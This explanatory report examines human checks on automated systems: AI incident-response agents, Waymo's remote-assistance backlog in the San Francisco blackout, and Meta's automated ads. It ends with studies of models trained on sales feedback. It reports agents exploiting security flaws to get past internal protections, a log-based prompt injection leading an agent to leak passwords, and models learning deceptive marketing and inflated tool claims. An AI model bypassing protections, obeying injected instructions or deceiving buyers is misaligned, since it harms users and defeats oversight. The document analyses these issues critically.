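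In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that agents should respond to alarms before any human does. He says AI now writes software so quickly that a team's speed is limited by how long people take to work out what broke. He adds that companies ignore many small warning signs because waking an engineer is expensive, and that they could monitor far more if an agent could investigate cheaply. In his scheme, the agent dismisses false alarms, fixes what it can and wakes an engineer only for problems it cannot solve. When a fix requires a code change, the agent explains its reasoning and an engineer approves or rejects the change. The scheme also allows automation to apply some fixes, which would close the loop.

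Tane is building a company, Polylane, around this idea. He suggests that teams try it by giving an agent read access to their monitoring data, letting it investigate their noisiest alarm for two weeks, and counting how often the engineers conclude anything that the agent did not. This is an easy way to find out whether an agent can handle routine alarms, but investigating a noisy alarm that everyone ignores reveals little about how the agent would cope with a rare, severe outage.

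Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to handle many problems well, but worries about one that they cannot handle and try to fix anyway. People who stepped in later would have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. He bases this worry partly on a talk by OpenAI about agents that exploited unknown security flaws to get past internal protections, which he would consider unreasonable behaviour in a colleague.

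The disagreement depends on whether an agent can recognize a problem it can't handle. Tane's scheme requires this, and there is some reason to doubt it. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents seldom acted on evidence that they were wrong. Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, but a simpler version of it happened during the October outage, when the load balancers kept removing healthy equipment until engineers switched the automation off. A company that lets agents make repairs would need a similar way to switch them off, and repair tools that work without them.

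AWS engineers used an AI model to analyse the October outage afterwards. They gave Amazon's Q the logs and the code, and it identified a failure at 11:49:33 pm. The addresses had disappeared at 11:48, so Q had found an effect of the fault rather than its cause. It still helped the engineers narrow their search. An agent with permission to act might have wasted time repairing the wrong thing.

The Kiro team's read-only agent avoids the worst of Hochstein's scenario because it cannot change the live system while it investigates. An engineer makes the decision, so customers have to wait for someone to read the diagnosis and act. In ambiguous cases, Somarouthu writes, the agent consults models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. It also increasingly drafts repairs, which a person must review.

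Read-only access does not remove every risk. In the slides *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko describes how an attacker could make an application write a malicious instruction into its logs. An agent that reads the logs might then follow the instruction and leak passwords. Budichenko would trust agents to sort alarms and do the initial analysis, but not to take high-risk actions without approval. However, Budichenko also warns that people approve AI suggestions without checking them.

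Amazon has also published a design that lets agents do more of the repair. One agent investigates, and another writes a fix that can change at most three files and can't delete anything. The second agent is supposed to make no changes if its instructions are ambiguous. A person approves the fix before it goes live. AWS reports that early users found the investigating agent identified the right cause 94% of the time. Even if that figure holds up, about one diagnosis in 17 would be wrong, and the reviewer would have to catch the mistake.

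Some vendors want to respond to incidents faster. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, December 2026) reported that NeuBird had launched a product that puts an agent in charge of the response and calls in people when it needs their judgement. A NeuBird executive said it could build and help roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to the customer's "approvals and gates". Nobody can read a patch in milliseconds, so at that speed the approval would have to be automatic or given in advance.

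## Waymo in the San Francisco blackout: when the human check was the bottleneck

Cities manage road traffic much as Amazon's software manages internet traffic, without anyone approving each change. London's transport authority, TfL, has used signals that adapt to traffic for more than 30 years, with control centre staff who supervise and can respond to incidents. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also runs cars that mostly operate without human input. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many of them blocked streets because they were waiting for a person to answer their requests for a check.

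### How adaptive signals work

The widely used Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System (SCATS) uses detectors in the road to measure how much traffic arrives at a junction and how fully it uses the green time. SCATS then adjusts the length of the signal cycle, how much of the cycle each phase gets, and the delay between one junction turning green and the next. The detectors measure the effect on traffic, and SCATS adjusts the timing again.

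Doha has more than 450 SCATS junctions. If each completed a cycle every 90 seconds and a person had to approve every cycle, the city would need 18,000 approvals an hour, each within 90 seconds.

US DOT's *Adaptive Signal Control and AI-Driven Analytics at New Jersey's Arterial Management Center* (2025) reports that delays on selected New Jersey roads fell by 10% to 30% after the state combined SCATS with traffic forecasting and central monitoring. The analysts used simulation for part of this comparison. The figure also measures the combined effect of all three, so SCATS alone may have achieved less.

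Delay is only a proxy for how well traffic signals work, and signals that reduce it can still be dangerous. Nader Nezhad and Mohammed (2026), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Improve Signalised Junction Safety Using SCATS Variations*, found that drivers in Doha ran red lights unusually often at quiet times when the signals let opposing straight-ahead traffic go together. Engineers programmed SCATS to skip that phase when traffic was light and to keep every direction on red for three or four seconds longer between greens. Red-light entries fell by about 18% at the altered junctions and hardly changed at comparison sites, while average delay rose by 3% to 5%. The change required people to notice that the system lacked a safety goal, but not to approve each green light afterwards.

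SCATS coordinates junctions across a network, and a failure at the centre of such a system can disrupt coordination over a wide area. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which each junction uses only local information. In a simple version, the signal compares the queue waiting to enter a road with the queue already on that road. If 12 cars are waiting to go north and 10 are queuing beyond the junction, the northbound "pressure" is 2. If 8 are waiting to go east and 1 is queuing there, the eastbound pressure is 7, so the eastbound cars get the green. The junctions don't have to wait for an answer from a central office, whereas Waymo's cars sometimes did.

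### What a confirmation check is

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. Before crossing, a car sometimes asks a remote assistance agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said the car then waits until an agent responds.

The agents do not steer the car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that they answer its questions and that it can reject their advice. But when a car cannot move until an agent answers, a human is in the loop for that decision, even if Waymo calls the answer advice. In Baum and Laux's terms, the agent is a gate. A car waiting for an answer at a junction delays everyone behind it, whereas a loan program waiting for approval delays only one applicant.

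### The afternoon of 20 December

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The utility, PG&E, said the major outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's cars had no notable trouble at first. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and agents took longer to respond. The filing does not explain why the surge came about two hours after the outage peaked. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

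Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog. The resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Outside experts had at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the agents.

The commission asks companies to count stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The count also includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so not all the stops were at dark signals. Even if every stop had been at one, most of the 7,000 crossings would have gone ahead without a long wait.

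*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a later city hearing, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That appears to be the number of stops, not cars, because only 829 Waymo cars entered the area during those hours and some stopped more than once.

Where the cars stopped mattered more than how many there were. According to SFCTA, at least three directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

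The city had trouble reaching Waymo, too. City dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The blackout had overloaded the hotline at the same time as the human checks on the cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the streets.

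### How a backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests arrived each minute, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose 30 requests arrive each minute and the agents clear 20:

backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

wait for a new request = backlog ÷ answers per minute

After 30 minutes, the backlog is 300 requests ((30 − 20) × 30). A car that asks for help at that point waits 15 minutes (300 ÷ 20), even though agents take no longer to answer each request than before. After an hour, the wait is 30 minutes.

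A system like this can go abruptly from working to failing. The same agents would keep up with 19 requests a minute, apart from short queues when several arrived at once, but at 21 a minute the backlog would grow by 60 requests an hour for as long as the surge lasted. This may be why Waymo's cars coped for much of the afternoon and then jammed within an hour. Delays also continue after the surge ends. If requests fell from 30 a minute to 10 once the backlog had reached 300, the agents would need another half hour to clear it.

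The example assumes that waiting cars do not create extra requests, which is probably too optimistic. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. He suggested that sorting and assigning requests poorly could increase delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. For example, if three Waymo cars are queuing in a lane and the one at the back asked for help first, answering it first achieves nothing, because an agent has to release the front car before the others can move. A system that handles each car's request separately could answer them in the wrong order. Smith was speculating before Waymo gave its explanation, and the company has not said how it ordered the requests that evening.

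### Why normal days give false confidence

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One agent for every 43 cars can be plenty if the cars need help at unrelated times.

Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an agent for 30 seconds once an hour. On average, 25 agents would be busy at any moment. If the requests were independent, the number busy would rarely exceed 40, and all 70 agents would practically never be busy at once. Now suppose a power cut makes 800 of the cars ask for help every five minutes. Those cars would need 80 agents and the other 2,200 about 18, so the company would need about 98 agents but have only 70.

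Growth makes this harder to see. If the fleet quadrupled, the average number of busy agents would rise from 25 to 100, but random variation would only double, so the number would rarely exceed 130. A manager planning for ordinary days would need 60% spare capacity with the small fleet (40 agents for an average of 25) but only 30% with the large one. But a citywide power cut affects more cars as the fleet grows. The company would become more efficient on normal days while having proportionally less spare capacity for a blackout.

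Correlated requests, unlike correlated errors, weaken a human check even if every answer is right, because the answers come too late. Software teams could face the same problem if a faulty update made hundreds of AI agents stop and ask for approval at the same time.

### Waymo's remedy

Waymo chose to send its remote agents fewer confirmation requests. It had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and decided they no longer suited the size of its fleet. It can now tell its cars that a region is blacked out, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". At the hearing in March 2026, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals in a regionwide outage, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power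 outage* (2026). Waymo has also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, so that it can respond sooner.

One decision about the whole region would replace many decisions about individual junctions. In the invented queue, this would stop the backlog from growing without adding agents, even if it only cut requests from 30 a minute to 19. But a mistake in that decision, or in how the cars respond to it, could affect every car in the region at once.

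Organisations usually benefit from cutting review time, but in this case the public stood to benefit too. On an ordinary day, a confirmation that arrives in ten seconds may be worth having even if it rarely prevents a mistake. The same check can be harmful in a blackout. If the confirmation takes 15 minutes, the car blocks the road, which mostly affects the people stuck behind it, so the check has to prevent much more harm to be justified.

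### What the critics would do instead

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", saying that Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as they started having problems.

Suspending service sooner would have helped. In the queue example, stopping new requests after ten minutes would leave a backlog of 100, while stopping them after 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and Waymo's suspension, would leave 550. But cars are still on the road after a suspension. Those with passengers have to finish their trips, which Waymo said was why it did not cancel rides immediately. A car returning to its depot may also have to cross more dark signals and request more confirmations, so pulling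 over nearby would relieve the agents sooner.

Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, wants the US government to regulate remote assistance and make sure companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she argues that remote operations exist so that humans are there when the system doesn't respond as it should. She and Koopman both favor requiring additional permits for fleets above a certain size.

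Backup staff are expensive, since they would have little to do on most days, but they could help with problems that Waymo has not anticipated. Waymo's remedy deals with dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might need help with rubble, closed bridges and damaged roads, and a message about a power cut would not help them handle these. Koopman wants companies to prove that they can handle an earthquake. He has also suggested disaster drills with city officials, which would show in advance how long the queue could get in an emergency.

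Waymo has since had trouble with other events that affect many cars at once. Dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, the company paused service in the city after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It is unclear whether slow responses from agents contributed to either event, and neither tested the new method for crossing dark signals.

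### What regulators changed

At a state commission conference in January 2026, Waymo withheld the number of stops as confidential, but it released the figure three weeks later. In April, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds. When emergency officials close off an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote staff, require more data on immobilised cars and let the DMV limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

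The 30-second rule addresses the 53 minutes that a city employee spent on hold. It doesn't apply to cars' requests for remote help, which wait in a different queue. The DMV's announcement covers the qualifications, permits and training of remote staff, but mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer and no minimum ratio of agents to cars. An order to leave an area could cause another surge in requests if hundreds of cars met unfamiliar conditions on the way out.

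### Whether fewer checks changed safety

No public evidence shows whether Waymo's cars have become more or less safe at dark signals since the company cut back on human checks. The most useful figure would be how often an agent told a car to wait when it would otherwise have gone. If agents almost never did this, the checks mainly caused delay, but if they did it once in every hundred requests, removing the checks could cause crashes in the next blackout. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose even how often their remote staff intervene. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance.

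At the March hearing, Waymo said its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco than human drivers. That is a good reason to want the cars on the road, but the figure doesn't show what effect the human checks had, and the cars cross dark signals too rarely for those crossings to change it much.

Remote agents can also introduce mistakes. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The car was able to reject bad advice but did not do so in this case. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it means that removing a human check could prevent some errors as well as let others through.

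Cars that act more decisively can also drive on when they should stop, which is the opposite of the mistake made in the blackout. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November 2026 after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. Nothing connects those incidents to the change at dark signals, and Waymo said those on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions.

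## Meta's automated advertising, and an experiment that trained AI on sales

Bad spending by an advertising system is harder to notice than a robotaxi that stops in the wrong place and holds up traffic. The advertiser may never find out, because the company that runs the ads usually also reports how well they worked. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has automated most of the decisions that advertisers used to make there, and it sometimes changes ads after an advertiser has approved them.

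### How the advertising loop works

An online advertising campaign repeats five steps:

1. Make several versions of an ad, with different pictures, wording or layouts.
2. Choose which people should see them.
3. Bid for the chance to show an ad whenever one of those people opens a page or an app.
4. Record who clicks or buys.
5. Move the budget towards the versions and audiences that did best, and start again.

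A marketer with a spreadsheet can do all of these except the bidding, perhaps once a week. Meta's Advantage+ tools can do all five continuously. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country, and some pictures and text, and the system decides who sees which version, where, and at what price. The system treats most of the advertiser's instructions about the audience as suggestions, and the main firm limits are location and minimum age. Advertisers can still choose settings by hand, but a campaign that excludes even one place where ads appear, such as Messenger, no longer qualifies for the fully automated tier.

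While a page loads, Meta's software narrows tens of millions of possible ads to thousands and then ranks those, so nobody could approve each decision. People can still approve an ad's pictures and text beforehand and study the results afterwards. But Meta's tools now rewrite text and alter or generate pictures, so customers may see an ad that nobody at the advertiser has approved.

### How close Meta is to full automation

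In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta could fully automate advertising by the end of 2026. According to Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation*, a business would enter a credit card number and a goal, and AI would do the rest. Marketers who spoke to Marketing Brew in April 2026 thought full automation was much further off.

Meta has since released tools for most of the work. In June, it announced a suite that needs only context and guidance from the advertiser (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). In July, it let any developer connect an AI application to its ad system. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) says that people can use these applications to create and optimise campaigns, so an advertiser's own AI agent could take over much of what its marketing staff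 still do. Some parts are unfinished. Meta's new image model, Muse Image, had not reached the ad tools by November (Rijo, 2026, *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked*).

Many advertisers have not automated everything the tools can. The agency Hawke Media told Marketing Brew that Advantage+ accounted for 60% to 70% of its spending with Meta, mostly to place ads and divide budgets. Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch had yet to find a client willing to use Meta's AI on its pictures and text. Agencies have a stake in this because full automation would remove much of their work. Small businesses without an agency may well automate more.

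### Why both sides want it

Meta's advertising business brought in about $196 billion in 2025, so a 1% improvement would be worth almost $2 billion a year. Meta also had a technical reason to automate. In April 2021, Apple removed most of the identifiers that Meta had used to follow people from an ad to a purchase. Meta now has to estimate many of the links between ads and purchases, which takes more data than any single advertiser has.

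Advertisers save labour and may get more sales for their money. One of Aaron Edwards's clients at The Charles Group, another agency, asked for 300 versions of an ad. The number rose to 1,000 once his team had planned five new concepts for each of four types of customer. A person spending two minutes on each version would need about 33 hours to check them all. A small shop could never test that many by hand, but it can let Advantage+ try up to 150 combinations automatically.

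Meta's interests and the advertiser's can still diverge. Meta earns money when advertisers keep spending, which depends on whether the reported results look good. The advertiser needs the ads to bring in sales that it would not otherwise have made.

### Who measures the results

The performance figures come from Rijo's explainer on Advantage+ and a long review by the trade site PPC Land:

| Comparison | Result | Who produced it |
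|---|---|---|
| Advantage+ shopping campaigns and advertisers' usual campaigns, 15 tests, 2022 | 12% lower cost per purchase | Meta |
| Advantage+ shopping campaigns and the US average, 2024 | $4.52 in revenue per dollar spent, compared with $3.71 | Meta with UC Berkeley |
| Advantage+ and manual campaigns, over 1,000 e-commerce campaigns | 44% lower cost per result | Strike Social, an advertising firm |
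| Purchases that Advantage+ caused and purchases that Meta reported, one test | Caused 17% of the reported number | Not named |

The 15 tests are probably the fairest comparison between automated and ordinary campaigns, because an A/B test splits an audience between the two. The results in the second and third rows may partly reflect which advertisers use Advantage+, since a shop with a large catalogue and plenty of sales data suits the system and might have done well without it.

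The last row is about a different question, whether the ads caused the purchases at all. Meta's reports credit an ad with a purchase when it can link the two, but some of those customers would have bought without seeing the ad. That gives two measures of success:

reported return = revenue credited to the ads ÷ ad spending

true return = revenue the ads caused ÷ ad spending

Suppose a shop spends $1,000 on Meta ads, and Meta credits them with 100 purchases of $40 each. The reported return is $4 per dollar. If the ads caused only 17 of those purchases, the true return is 68 cents per dollar, and the shop loses money even before paying for the goods.

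One test of one advertiser does not show that Meta's figures are usually this far out, but there is reason to expect some gap, because ads can get credit for sales that would have happened anyway. Somebody who has already put a pair of shoes in an online basket, for example, will probably buy them without seeing an ad. A closed loop that optimises credited purchases will tend to spend more on showing ads to such people. Credited purchases are only a proxy for extra sales, so the loop can increase credited purchases without increasing extra sales.

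Advertisers can measure the true return by withholding ads from a random group of people and comparing how much the two groups buy. Meta offers these tests, called conversion lift studies, but runs them on its own platform. An advertiser that wants an independent answer can stop advertising in some cities and look for a drop in its own sales records.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that advertisers will eventually not need to measure results themselves and can just read the results Meta gives them. Agency executives objected that Meta would be "checking their own homework". Ori Gold, who runs the agency Bench Media, treats Meta's reported return as useful evidence but also checks it against the client's wider business results (Gray, 2026, *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*).

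Clicks are an even weaker proxy than purchases. PPC Land describes campaigns for brands aimed at women aged 22 to 35 in which the system showed ads to men and to people over 64, because older users clicked more often. A marketer would have seen at once that these were the wrong customers, but the system was rewarded for finding them because they clicked.

There is little independent evidence on AI-made pictures. Edge Marketing, an Australian agency, ran otherwise identical ads for a month, one with an AI-generated background and one with the original. The AI version got five purchases and the original none, but the AI version also received twice the spending. If the two ads were equally good, each purchase would have a two-thirds chance of coming from the AI version, and all five would come from it about 13% of the time. Edge Marketing drew no broad conclusion from the test. Daniel Johnson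 of We Scale Startups told Marketing Brew that Meta's creative tools consistently did worse in his experiments than the outside AI systems he uses.

### Budgets that disappeared in hours

The best-documented failures of Meta's spending system date from 2024. On 14 February, according to PPC Land, one agency saw Meta use up 75% of daily budgets within hours, while the price of showing an ad a thousand times rose from under $28 to about $250. On 23 April, Meta spent the entire daily budgets of thousands of accounts within hours. One online shop lost $13,000 in three hours and got no results.

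A daily budget caps the loss but not how fast the money is spent. Spread evenly over a day, $13,000 is about $540 an hour, and Meta spent it eight times as fast. A speed limit like the one AWS put on its server-removal tool would have reduced the loss. If spending had been limited to twice the even hourly rate, the shop would have lost at most about $3,250 in those three hours. But the limit would also stop the system from spending heavily in a good hour.

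Advantage+ is not to blame for all of this. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* describes malfunctions that recur in late October and November, including severe delivery problems in 2017 and 2018, years before Advantage+ existed. But advertisers who control fewer settings have fewer ways to protect themselves when something breaks.

### Ads that nobody approved

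The more recent complaints are about the ads' content. The clothing brand True Classic aims its ads mainly at men aged 30 to 45. Meta replaced its best-performing ad, which showed a young man in a matching fleece set, with an AI-generated picture of a smiling grandmother in an armchair. Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (2026) says the picture ran for several days before customers told the company about it.

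In June 2026, an ad for the outdoor retailer REI showed a bicycle with two sets of handlebars. OECD's *Meta AI Alters REI Bike Ad, Causing Consumer Backlash* (2026) lists the ad as an AI incident that misrepresented the product. REI said Meta had "auto-enrolled" it in a tool that altered a picture supplied by the bicycle's maker. In both cases, the advertiser's staff had checked a different picture from the one customers saw, so the public caught the error after the ad ran.

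Checking an ad carefully before launch may not help, either. Susan Harangi of Edge Marketing told Gray that Meta could switch on new AI features for ads that were already running. Several agencies also reported a bug that turned the settings back on after the agencies had switched them off, according to The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools*.

Some errors in automated ads are easy to miss. Gold's agency has found cropped images that hid a disclaimer and rewritten text that changed the meaning of an offer. In November 2026, Hutchinson reported in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* that Meta could add a discount from a shop's website to an ad even when the shop had made that ad by copying one with promotions turned off. The ad looks normal to customers, and the shop may have to honour the price or explain why it won't.

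None of these reports includes an error rate. Business Insider interviewed eight advertisers and agency executives who all said that cleaning up after Meta's AI had become routine, but people with complaints are more likely to talk to a reporter. Meta says millions of advertisers find the tools valuable. By mid-2024, more than a million advertisers were making over 15 million ads a month with Meta's generative AI. If one in a thousand had a serious fault, that would be 15,000 faulty ads a month, so the tools could work well for most advertisers and still regularly produce bizarre ads.

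### Who paid, and what Meta changed

The advertisers bore most of the direct cost. After the April 2024 overspending, some got back only 50% to 67% of their money, as credit for more ads. At those rates, a business that lost $13,000 would still have lost about $4,300 to $6,500 after the refund. Abigail Hogue, a marketer whose campaign Meta's AI had garbled around Valentine's Day, asked for a refund and was still waiting weeks later. Customers who bought something that did not match the picture bore some of the cost too.

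Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, relays Adweek's reading of Meta's new terms, which took effect on 30 October 2026. The terms explicitly make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI features create or change, including features that Meta itself switches on. Earlier wording held advertisers responsible only when they chose to use the tools. Businesses accept the new terms by continuing to advertise, without signing anything.

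Meta told Business Insider that advertisers must review the AI's output, but PPC Land notes that they cannot preview every variation the system generates. Because some features change live ads, a single review before launch is also inadequate. Meta has less reason to prevent errors when advertisers bear the losses, and advertisers often cannot prevent the errors themselves.

Meta has added some controls. Since March 2026, it has saved advertisers' opt-outs from its creative tools for future campaigns. Previously, the tools came back on by default. Advertisers can also upload their logos, colours and fonts to keep AI-made versions consistent, and a setting in Meta's Commerce Manager lets them stop Meta from reusing discounts from their websites. But in October, Adweek reported that agencies were still finding translations, links and AI images they hadn't requested, and that at least one had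 pulled running ads to remove these additions.

Agencies now spend some of the time they used to spend making ads on checking them. Gold says a tool meant to cut production time "can simply move that time into review". His agency lets Meta decide which approved ad to show to whom, which he thinks it does very well, but keeps tight human control over what the ads say and how they look. When Meta's AI produces something unacceptable, his staff pause the ad, switch the feature off, restore the approved version and check what customers see after republishing. This division makes sense because a poor choice of audience wastes some money and may show up in the results within days, whereas a false claim can mislead a customer even if the ad sells well.

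### Training a model on what sells

Advantage+ learns which ad to show from what people click and buy. A company could also train the AI that writes the ads on those clicks and purchases. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this training affects a language model's honesty. "Moloch" is a name for competition that pushes everyone towards an outcome nobody wants.

The two Stanford researchers used 1,024 Amazon descriptions of electronics for training and another 1,024 for testing. A model wrote a one-paragraph sales pitch from each description, with instructions to stay true to it. It wrote two pitches for each training product, and 20 simulated customers read both, wrote down their thoughts and chose which pitch they would buy from. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated all the customers from short character biographies, one of which clearly described Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

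El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. The first, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the pitch that most customers preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and discards the other. Training then makes the winning text more probable by reducing this quantity, where P is the probability the model gives to a text:

loss = −log P(winning reasoning and pitch, given the product)

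The second method, text feedback, adds the customers' comments. The model also has to predict what each of the 20 customers wrote about the two pitches:

loss = −log P(winning reasoning and pitch, given the product) − sum of log P(each customer's comments, given the product and both pitches)

A customer's choice shows only which pitch won, but the comments may also show why. For instance, if several customers liked the mention of a soft material, the model can learn that mentioning materials helps sell a product.

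After training, each model competed against its untrained version on the 1,024 test products. To detect deception, El and Zou asked GPT-4o whether each pitch involved conduct that US consumer law would probably consider unfair or deceptive. Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 sales pitches compared. In one example, the untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of. The model trained with text feedback described the case as soft, flexible silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

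### How large the effect was

The experiment's headline result was a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure is in percentage points, while the second is a relative increase. Each customer had to buy one of two products, so two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The trained Llama model won 56.3%. Deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of all pitches, an increase of 0.32 percentage points, or about three more in 1,024.

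The figures also come from different training runs. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3-point gain, and its deception rate rose by 5.7% in relative terms. Text feedback produced the 14.0% rise, with a sales gain of 5.9 points. The table matches each of the paper's headline increases in bad behaviour with the gain from the same run:

| Behaviour | Model and method | Gain in win rate | Before training | After training | Relative rise |
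|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 5.70% | 6.97% | 22.3% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 26.69% | 30.01% | 12.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |
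| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.60% | 1.86% | 16.3% |

In the election test, the models wrote campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and in the social media test they wrote posts about news articles. El and Zou told the models to stay faithful to the source in both tests. The judge counted any number that did not appear in the source as disinformation. That definition would include a true figure the model remembered from elsewhere, as well as an invented death toll.

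The 14.0% figure is less reliable than it looks. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two of those rounds it flagged 2.54% of them both before and after training, so the entire rise comes from the other round. With about 25 flagged pitches in each set, a difference of three could easily be due to chance.

The overall pattern is more convincing. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second set of customers, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, method and customer set. The clearest case was Llama trained with text feedback on the second set, where misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58% and every round of judging after training gave a higher figure than any round before training. Other behaviours were less consistent. Disinformation on social media fell by 15% and 29% for Llama with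 the original customers, and election disinformation did not rise on average with the second set.

Success in selling also may not have caused the deception. When Qwen was trained on the original customers, its sales rose by only 0.1 and 0.5 points, but its misrepresentation rose by 57% and 40%, from a base of 0.91%. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones. A model trained on randomly chosen pitches would have helped to show whether the customers' preferences caused the increase or whether any training of this kind would have led to more misrepresentation.

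Deception also can't explain most of the sales gain. If the 2.60% of pitches flagged as deceptive had won over every customer, they would have added about 1.3 points to the win rate, but the actual gain was 5.9. The models mostly became more persuasive in ways the judge didn't object to, and the extra false claims look more like a by-product. This is awkward for a company, because it would see the improvement in its sales figures but not the false claims. A human reviewer would have to read about 38 pitches, on average, to find a deceptive one.

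### What simulated customers leave out

The gain in persuasiveness also held for people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the participants chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The test covered only one model and one method and did not examine whether people preferred the deceptive pitches in particular.

Neither the participants nor the simulated customers received a product. A real buyer who expected silicone and got hard plastic might return the case or leave a bad review, and training on those reactions could teach a model to avoid false claims. El and Zou therefore suggest that real feedback might reduce the problem. Whether it does depends on what the loop records, since an advertising system that counts purchases and ignores refunds would reward the silicone claim just as the simulation did.

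The models were also small and are now old, and larger models may respond differently. El and Zou tried to fine-tune a model on election content, which OpenAI's systems blocked, but they encountered no comparable restriction for sales or social media. This kind of training is therefore realistic for sales, whatever the size of the effect.

### Newer models selling to AI buyers

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these limits. The researchers studied ten real data-gathering tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, which AI agents can use to look up facts such as a product's price. Before the experiment, they ran every tool on 30 products or accounts to find out which of 12 kinds of information it could return. They could then check each tool's description against what the tool did, and used an AI judge only to list what the description claimed.

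An AI agent acting as the seller wrote each tool's description and could revise it over 19 rounds. Its instructions were only to get the tool selected more often, and didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. Nobody trained the sellers on the results. The buyers were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which chose a tool for each question from the descriptions alone.

Tang and colleagues tested five production models as sellers, and all five made more and more claims about their tools, including claims the tools usually could not fulfill. On Amazon, the original descriptions contained an average of 0.4 such claims. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with four of the models and to 5.6 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

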